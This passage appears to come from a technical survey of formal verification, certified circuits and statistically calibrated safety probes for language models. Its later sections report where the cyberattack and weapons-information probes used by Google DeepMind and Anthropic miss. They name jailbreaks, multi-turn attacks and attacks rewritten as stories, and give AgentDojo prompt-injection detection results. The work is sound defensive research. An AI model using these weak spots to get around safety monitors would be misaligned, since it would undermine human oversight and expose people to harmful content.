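VNN-COMP 2026, the latest edition of the annual competition for these tools, gives an idea of how much splitting adds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. A deliberately simple baseline that tried an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, found 544 proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor. Splitting can still take too long. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to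 finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

A sound algorithm can also have a faulty implementation. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such results and came second. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

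### Bounding the input set

Many latent constraints limit a linear score, so their allowed region is a half-space, $w \cdot h \le c$. This is a poor input set for a verifier because it is unbounded in most directions. In the first example, if we keep only the condition $h_1 \ge 1$, the state $(100, 100)$ is allowed, and its margin is −98.5. If the remaining layers are linear, so that $m(h) = q \cdot h + b$, the margin has a lower bound on the half-space only if $q$ is zero or points opposite to $w$. Otherwise, moving in some direction lowers the margin without limit and never raises the score. A minimum score, like LiSeCo's, doesn't solve this, because the state can still move freely at right angles to $w$.

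Normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before attention reads it, limits the size of attention's inputs but weakens the half-space constraint. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that, before the learned scaling, no normalised coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state vector. For GPT-2 small this limit is about 28. But normalisation also discards the state's magnitude. If $c$ is positive, we can shrink any state until its score is below $c$ without changing its normalised version, apart from the effect of a small constant. The half-space then excludes almost nothing that the next attention part could read. If $c$ is negative, it excludes at most half of the possible directions.

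Designers therefore have to add conditions that make the set bounded:

| Addition | What the proof covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Allowed states with $\lVert h\rVert \le R$ | Longer states |
| Box | Allowed states whose coordinates all stay within recorded ranges | States with even one coordinate outside its range |
| Convex hull | Allowed states that are weighted averages of recorded ones | Every other state, including nearly all new ones in high dimensions |
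| Small ball | Allowed states very close to one recorded state | Usually the states of all other texts |

A norm limit is easy to check, but it allows an enormous set of states, and a verifier may find counterexamples there that no text produces. A box that limits each coordinate to its recorded range is smaller but needs a lot of data. If designers record $n$ independent states, a given coordinate of a new state from the same distribution has a chance of about $2/(n+1)$ of falling outside the box's range. For states with 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 recordings leave an average of about eight coordinates of a new state out of range. With a million recordings, the average falls to 0.008, so the box contains at least 99% of new states. These estimates may not hold for an attacker's prompts, which may not follow the same distribution.

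The convex hull is the tightest of these sets that contains all the recorded states and the points between them. But the hull of 1,000 states has at most 999 dimensions, so it misses almost every new state in a space of 4,096. Casadio and colleagues say that computing hulls precisely is infeasible in high dimensions, which is why verification work usually uses boxes instead. Zhang and colleagues use less computation by enclosing the hull of five paraphrases in a larger set. They build this set by starting from the average and allowing five independent moves, one towards or away from each paraphrase. Some coordinates in the set range up to 3,500 times as widely as in the small ball they otherwise use. All five paraphrases must have the same number of tokens.

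A run-time check can handle states the proof doesn't cover by stopping the program whenever a state leaves the bounded set. The proof then applies to every state the check lets through.

The verifier can also analyse the correction itself. The smallest correction that enforces a linear limit subtracts a multiple of $w$ proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h - c)$, so it acts as a ReLU layer with a single neuron. Designers can place this layer before the remaining layers and use a box of uncorrected states as the input set. The proof then covers exactly the states that the correction produces from that box.

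### Attention, normalisation and depth

Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. If a query value $q$ and a key value $k$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, their product satisfies two linear upper bounds:

$$qk \le q - k + 1, \qquad qk \le k - q + 1$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1. The first upper bound gives 3 and the second gives −1, which is exact. If the signs were reversed, the first would be exact instead. An earlier verifier for transformers used the same bound in every case. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a ReLU to express the smaller of the two bounds, which lets them choose a blend of the two with α-CROWN's slope search. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, this proved robustness for regions with up to 3.6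 times the earlier verifier's radius.

Attention then turns the products into weights that sum to 1, but bounding each weight separately ignores this constraint. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. The first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and must be smaller than the first. The intervals alone would allow the first and second to be equal.

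Normalisation divides by the spread of a state's coordinates, so when that spread is small, the result is very sensitive to small changes in the state. Researchers often avoid this problem by changing the model, so their proofs do not cover ordinary transformers. Liu and colleagues use a normalisation that skips the division, and VNN-COMP's vision transformers use batch normalisation, which divides by constants fixed after training.

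Looseness also builds up with depth. Take $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, and let one layer compute their sum and their difference. If the next layer adds these two results, it gets $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2, 2]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[-4, 4]$, which is twice as wide. If this doubling recurred at each of twenty layers, the range would be about a million times too wide. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals to save memory, the lower bound moved by less than a millionth in a digit classifier with two layers, by 5.6 in one with four and by 792 in one with six.

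Even CROWN can fail on real language models. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove which token an attention head in GPT-2's second layer attends to most. CROWN succeeded in 0.2% of cases, plain intervals in 27%, and their own method in 48%. Attacks failed to change the most-attended token in 78% of cases, so if the bounds from Zhang's method are correct, the share of cases where that token cannot change is between 48% and 78%.

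### From one token to a whole answer

A positive margin guarantees an acceptable token only for a single step, and only if the system always picks the highest-scoring token. If the system samples instead, and a verifier proves that the probability of a forbidden token is at most 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one forbidden token in 500 could still be as high as 39%.

The sampled token also becomes an input to the next step, so following every possible continuation multiplies the number of cases by the vocabulary size at each step. A one-step proof can avoid this by applying to every new token, provided that its input set covers the states at every position the remaining layers read and the program checks those states again at each step. Covering every position makes the input set much larger, since an answer with 500 tokens has 500 hidden states at each layer.

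Other methods work with the generated text directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and checks properties of a bounded version of that chain over several steps. BEAVER, which *Veriphi* (2026) describes, systematically explores possible texts under "prefix-closed" constraints. If a text satisfies such a constraint, so does every beginning of that text. For example, if the constraint bans a word, the search can abandon all continuations of a text that contains it. These methods handle repeated sampling, but they do not show what is guaranteed when the hidden state lies in a given region.

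### The embedding gap

People want guarantees about sentences, but a verifier proves facts about regions of vectors. Almost every point near a photograph is another image, but sentences are discrete, so most vectors near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

In one study, small balls around embedded sentences were easier to verify than large ones but contained fewer other sentences. Boxes drawn around a sentence and several of its rewordings, and rotated to fit the group more closely, were both easier to verify than the balls and more likely to contain new rewordings. Part of the improvement came from the boxes' size and part from their shape. Training the classifier on difficult points from inside such boxes made it even easier to verify, without reducing how many new rewordings the boxes contained.

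The embedding can also put sentences with different meanings in the same region. One of Casadio and colleagues' classifiers must recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model reworded such a question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If the embedding places this sentence in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. They therefore recommend reporting how often such errors occur alongside the share of regions verified.

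VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark comes from this work and contains 1,080 problems about disclosing that a chatbot isn't human and about medical safety. The classifiers take 30 numbers as input and have 128 hidden neurons. The proof does not cover the much larger network that turns sentences into those numbers. A system can still embed each real sentence and check whether the result lies in a verified box, and it can check a language model's hidden states in the same way. With this check, the embedding gap does not invalidate the proof, but designers do not know in advance how many prompts the proof will cover or whether those prompts mean what they assume.

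### How large a transformer can verifiers handle?

The table lists some transformers that researchers tried to verify in 2026. In each case, they tried to prove that a small change to the input leaves some answer the same.

| Model | Size | Permitted change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 2–3 layers, at most 76,000 parameters | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | Predicted class |
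| Sentiment classifiers of Liu and colleagues | Up to 6 layers | One word's embedding, within a small ball | Predicted sentiment |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million parameters | Every embedding coordinate, by up to 0.002 | Most probable next token |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million parameters | Every embedding coordinate, by up to 0.0005 | Most attended token in the second layer |

A large parameter count doesn't necessarily make a network hard to verify. VNN-COMP also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the classifier has no attention, and some of its verification problems allow only a single pixel to change.

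The GPT-2 results, by Zhang and colleagues, are among the largest for language models. To keep the bounds from loosening with each layer, they approximate the whole stack of layers with one linear function around the original input and add a remainder for the error. For GPT-2 small, they certified that the top token stayed ahead of the next 19 candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of 50. For GPT-2 medium, they certified which token received the most attention in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input.

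These certificates are weaker than proofs in the sense used here, which need a remainder at least as large as the true error everywhere in the set. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that guarantees this, but their reported results for all of GPT-2 small use an estimate from sampled points, doubled for safety. They describe the results as sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 small and a smaller model, but sampling can still miss the point where the error is largest.

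The input sets are also tiny. In the reported calibration, a change of 0.002 covers at most 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of another token. The set around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, so the certificate doesn't cover synonyms or typing errors.

Proofs like this are still far from covering a deployed chatbot. Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models people use as chatbots and one that LiSeCo can control, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Its users write prompts of any length and read answers of hundreds of tokens. They want those answers to be harmless, which is much harder to state as a property than an unchanged top token. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expects progress in bound-based methods to make it feasible to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That seems most plausible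 when the constraint is applied at a late layer, so that few layers remain to be analysed, or when a circuit explanation shortens the proof. But a faster verifier alone would not be enough, because the region it covers must also contain the hidden states of many different prompts.

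## Using a circuit explanation to make a proof feasible

Bound propagation treats every component of a network alike, although many components may barely affect the property in question. If researchers know which components produce a behaviour, a proof can compute the effect of those exactly and bound the rest crudely. Let $m_C(x)$ be the margin that the known components produce on input $x$, and let $R$ be the most that everything else could change it. Then

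$$m(x) \ge m_C(x) - R$$

If $m_C$ is always at least 3 and $R$ is 2, the margin is at least 1 and the proof succeeds. If the best provable bound is $R = 5$, the proof fails, even if the other components never change the margin by more than 0.1.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models had one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

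In the trained models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a number that is 10 above another gets more than 200,000 times as much. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The last number in the sequence can also affect the output without passing through the head, but this path contributes little.

Each proof combines a theorem with a computation. The theorem states that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The computation is a run of that program on one model's weights, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. One theorem therefore covers all 151 models, and only the computation has to be repeated for each one. Gross and colleagues built 102 such proof strategies.

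### One strategy, step by step

The simplest strategy runs the model on every sequence. A "cubic" strategy, named for how its cost grows with the number of possible tokens, needs far fewer cases. To see why, take a wrong answer $r$. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number at position $i$, let $v_i$ be how strongly copying that number favours $r$ over the right answer, and let $u$ be the effect of the direct path. The score of $r$ minus the score of the right answer is

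$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} + u \;=\; \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + u)}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the model ranks the right answer higher exactly when the sum in the numerator is negative. If we ignore the order of the numbers, each number adds a term $T$ to this sum, and that term depends on no other numbers except the largest and the last.

For the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, the sum is $T_{50} + T_{12} + T_{31} + T_7$. This is the average of the sums for 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. If both are negative, so is their average, so a model that gets both sequences right must also get the original right. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of the third number. Order has a small effect in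 the real models, and the proof covers it by assuming the worst order.

That assumption makes the proof reject some sequences that the model gets right. The table compares the average results for four strategies.

| Strategy | Cases it considers | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
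| Sub-cubic | As above, but with all numbers well below the largest treated as one group | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | As above, with cheaper and cruder error bounds for both | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

The estimate for brute force looks too high. It assumes about 8 million operations per sequence, but a model with some 8,300 parameters needs roughly 65,000. With the lower figure, brute force would take about $2^{40}$ operations, still some 30,000 times as many as the cubic proof. The last two strategies take about the same amount of computation, and their totals would grow at the same rate in larger models. The quadratic one uses fewer operations to bound attention and the direct path, but both have to multiply out the matrices that determine what the head copies.

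The sub-cubic proofs rely on more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, the program can use a worst-case value for what the head copies from them. It also bounds different parts of the model separately, which loses information if they depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes $-y$ and another contributes $y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between 0 and 0.1. Minimising the parts separately gives −10, although their sum is never negative. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average over $z$, which is $y + 0.05$, into the first part. The two minimums are then 0.05 and −0.05, which add up to 0, the correct minimum. Without this rearrangement, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

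The quality of the explanation matters as well as its detail. The sub-cubic proofs can simplify the attention scores by assuming that each score depends only on the size of the number attended to. The more closely a model satisfied this assumption, the higher the accuracy a proof of the same length could establish.

### The unexplained remainder

The explanation never accounts for everything in the weights. The rest often looks like random noise, and a proof has to cover the worst effect it could have. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the small errors could in theory combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

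If two vectors each contain 4,096 random errors of size $\epsilon$, with random signs, their dot product is typically about $64\epsilon^2$, because most of the errors cancel. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the dot product is $4{,}096\epsilon^2$, 64 times larger. After three such multiplications in a row, a worst-case bound could overstate the error by a factor of about 262,000. Ruling out the worst case requires showing that the signs don't all agree, and there may be no short argument for that. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

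Later work has extended the method to other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned operations from group theory, and found that a more complete explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations by accuracy and simplicity. People wrote all these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can read several layers at once. But the crosscoder's reconstructions became less accurate in deeper layers, and a proof would have to bound everything the crosscoder missed.

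### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

Compact proofs begin with an explanation that a person found. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to find the circuit. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays close to the full model's for every input in a region $Z$:

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model's output and $f_C$ is the circuit's output with all other components held at constant values, usually zero. A component may never be zero in normal use, so the paper also defines patching-robust circuits. The output of such a circuit must stay within $\delta$ of $f_G$ for a few reference inputs whenever the other components take values that some input in a region could produce.

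Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They join them because verifiers analyse one network at a time, and bounding each output separately would not be enough. If each output could be anywhere between 0 and 10, the bounds would allow a difference of 10 even for identical networks. For patching, the model in this pair receives a separate input, and its activations fill in the components that the circuit lacks.

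### Four meanings of "minimal"

A small circuit is easier to understand, and leaves less room for unrelated behaviour if a system runs only that circuit. But "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by exclusive or (XOR), which cancels any two equal terms. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the components are

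$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit matches the network if it does the same for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the match | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
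| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | $v_1$ |

The second example is not subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which still matches. The paper's quasi-minimal example, $v_1$ to $v_5$, is also locally minimal, because removing any one component changes the output. The full network shows the difference between quasi-minimal and locally minimal, because removing $v_6$ from it has no effect.

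The main algorithm starts with the whole model and tries to remove each component once. It keeps each removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still matches. Repeating this until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, while a faster binary search guarantees only quasi-minimality.

A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. XOR violates this condition, because $v_1$ matches but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for circuits that are both input-robust and patching-robust. They assume that the patching region contains the input region, and that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. Real networks will rarely satisfy the second assumption exactly, since later activations depend on earlier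 ones.

To find the smallest circuit, another algorithm looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. When the condition above holds, every matching circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, no matching circuit can have fewer than two components. The algorithm searched for blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits from the main algorithm were the same size as the resulting lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

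### What certification costs on vision models

Hadad and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that tests each removal only on sample images. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether each circuit stayed close to the model throughout a small region around those images. The sizes in the table are averages.

| Network | Components | Size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Size, certified | Time, certified |
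|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were all robust by construction and contained at most about three extra components on average. Sampling took less than a second per circuit. In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed constants were robust.

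Each circuit covers only the regions around three images, usually of the same class, so none of them explains how the network recognises a digit in general. Fewer neurons can be removed when the regions are larger. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

For the classifiers, the guarantee also allows the prediction to change. It limits the change in the correct class's score to 2 for digits and 5 for traffic signs, but another class's score could still rise above it. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if every score stays within $\delta$ of its original value and the model's top score leads by more than $2\delta$. When Hadad and colleagues required every digit score to stay within 4, the circuits kept 28.1 neurons on average. When they required only that the top class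 keep half its lead over the runner-up, the circuits kept 12.0.

### Building a transformer that a solver can check

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changes the transformer to make proofs about its circuits easier. The proofs use an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. Such solvers handle linear arithmetic well, so Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and the feed-forward activation with a variant of ReLU. Somani then used fine-tuning to remove the normalisation layers with almost no loss in language modelling performance.

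For a circuit and a stated set of prompts, the framework checks four properties:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Changes that should not matter to the task leave the choice unchanged.
- Every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the final hidden state leave the choice unchanged.

The last property has an exact formula because only a linear layer follows the final hidden state. If $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the output weights for the chosen token and its rival, changing every coordinate of that state by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the margin by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$, so the choice is safe exactly when the margin is larger than this bound.

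A transformer with about 8,000 parameters passed all four checks on two tasks: choosing a single or double closing quotation mark, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Each task had only 128 inputs.

Encoding a circuit directly was still intractable at the scale of GPT-2. The solver would have to handle the products inside attention that Liu and colleagues approximated, and with vectors of 768 numbers, these products become enormous nonlinear formulas.

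Finding an exact circuit was also difficult. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit was right on 255 of 256. The search eventually found a circuit that was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore built a circuit for the quotation task, replacing the learned attention patterns in two heads with short programs that select earlier tokens by their identity and position. Somani first trained the whole model to work with these programs. This restored its accuracy, but removing the programs then made no difference to its choices. The successful version trained only the program heads' own weights and froze everything else. The final circuit has three connections, from the embedding through the first feed-forward layer and one program head to the output. It passed all four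 checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

Running the circuit on each prompt would have shown that it agrees with the reference program on those prompts. The formal method adds a guarantee that the agreement holds under continuous changes to the final hidden state of up to 0.015 per coordinate for every prompt. The proof doesn't cover other prompts, and a solver found a counterexample among them. The proof also covers only the choice between two quotation marks, not whether the model would write a quotation mark at all.

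For circuits that are too hard to encode, Somani uses a surrogate, a small ReLU network that reproduces the circuit's choices on a limited set of abstract inputs. The solver then looks for an input on which a proposed program and the surrogate disagree. It found none for brackets. The program for quotation marks had matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found that it disagreed with the surrogate on a three-token input, a double quotation mark with an exclamation mark on each side. This is an easy way to refute an explanation, but a successful proof is about the surrogate and applies to the circuit only if the two agree on every input in the set.

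### Running only the certified circuit

A certified circuit could become a latent constraint if the system held every component outside it at the constant value used in the proof. The signal would be the activations of those components, the allowed region would contain only the constants, and the action would be to overwrite any other value. The proof would then apply to the computation that actually runs. If the verifier had certified the circuit for a range of outside values, the system could instead leave those components running and clip their activations to that range.

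Switching off the rest of the model matters because models often have more than one route to the same behaviour. With both program heads removed, Somani's full model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, using a route it already had before anyone installed the programs. Constraining only the program heads would therefore have given little control over the model's choices, whereas a system that runs only the certified circuit has no other route.

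Such a system can do only one task. The pharmacy could use a circuit to decide whether an order exceeds the maximum dose, but not to write advice, which uses most of the model. The pharmacy would also need to check that each input belongs to the certified set. That check is easy for a list of 1,280 prompts, but a table of answers would then work as well as the circuit. The approach is useful only when the set is too large to list but the system can still check whether an input belongs to it.

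Neither Hadad and colleagues nor Somani uses a certified circuit as a safeguard in a deployed system or tests one against attackers. Their tasks have answers that are easy to check, whereas nobody can write a short reference program that decides what is "harmful". Their certificates start from pixels, listed prompts or the final hidden state. To support a constraint at a middle layer, a proof would have to start from the set of hidden states allowed there and follow the circuit to the output. As of August 2026, compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

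## Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Verifiers can't yet analyse a deployed chatbot, but developers can run it on many inputs and count the failures. If the test inputs are independent draws from a distribution $D$, the count gives an upper bound on the failure rate for new inputs from $D$, however large the model is.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose testers sample 3,000 responses and find no harmful ones. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

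$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. That rate would still produce 10,000 harmful responses in ten million. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. With no failures in $n$ trials, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

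The bound also depends on how the testers grade the responses. If they use a classifier that misses half of all harmful responses, a clean result only shows that the rate is below 0.2%. The trials must be independent too. If the testers wrote 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and the model fails on either all of a template's prompts or none of them, they have only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

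### Setting a probe's threshold

The most widely used latent constraint is probably the stop rule. A probe scores the hidden states, and if the score reaches a threshold, the system refuses or passes the conversation to a larger classifier. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing the threshold so that the expected loss on a new case is at most a chosen $\alpha$.

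Developers first collect $n$ calibration cases that they did not use to train the probe, and define a loss of at most $B$ for each. To limit missed attacks, they can use only harmful requests and set the loss to 1 if the probe misses the request and 0 if it catches it. They then choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{total calibration loss} + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With $n = 999$, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the probe may miss at most 9 of the calibration cases. The probability that it misses the next harmful request is then at most 1%.

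To see why, add the next request to the 999 and consider the highest threshold that misses at most 10 of the 1,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the requests. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, the next request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so this threshold misses it with probability at most 10/1,000. The developers don't know the next request's score, but adding $B$ assumes the worst about it, so their threshold is never higher than this one, and a lower threshold never misses more requests.

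The last step requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold. A loss that counts missed attacks meets this condition, because the probe still catches everything it caught before when the threshold is lowered.

The calibration cases determine what the bound means. If developers used ordinary traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that never stopped anything would miss 0.1% of all cases and meet the 1% target. A useful bound on misses needs hundreds of labelled attacks. Harmless cases are easier to collect, so many methods bound false alarms instead. As *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out, a bound on false alarms does not limit the share of unsafe cases the detector misses.

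### An average over calibration sets

The 1% in this guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. Developers usually calibrate once and then use the same threshold for millions of requests, so their true miss rate depends on which calibration set they happened to draw. If the cases are independent and no two scores are equal, a threshold set to miss exactly 9 of 999 calibration cases has a true miss rate above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the developers could allow only 4 misses among the 999.

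Learn-then-Test, a related method, gives this stronger kind of guarantee. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit how often inputs to a safety probe are sent to a larger model. A second probe predicts how much the larger model would improve on the safety probe's score, and an input is sent if this prediction is above a threshold. The method tests candidate thresholds in order, starting with the one that sends the fewest inputs. It accepts each one if the calibration data rule out a rate above the limit, and stops at the first that fails. When the limit was 35% of inputs, this was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than sending the inputs on which the safety probe was least certain.

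Learn-then-Test can also control two rates at once. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses it on a probe that predicts failures in robot-control models. The two rates are those of false alarms and of failures the probe doesn't catch early enough. If no threshold keeps both within their limits, the method sets none.

The number of samples limits how low a failure rate anyone can certify. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's experiments, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% limit. In another, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave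 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. A different probe on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

A probe may also score an agent many times during one task. If each score has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, ten scores produce at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ of harmless tasks. Developers can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each task, so that each task counts as one case.

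### Stop rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the prompt's hidden states at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful request in a prompt of up to a million tokens. The researchers selected a probe that computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. The table compares probe error rates, in percent, with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

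| Test set | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
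| Misses, known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Misses, attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a system that accepts prompts the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

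They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. This method gives no conformal guarantee. They also deliberately tested on different kinds of data from those used for validation, so the validation and test cases were not exchangeable. The same probe at the same threshold missed anywhere from 2.4% to 42.5% of attacks, so a miss rate measured on one mix of attacks is a poor guide to the miss rate on another.

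In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system that monitors both prompts and answers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it generates text. In training, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token would not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

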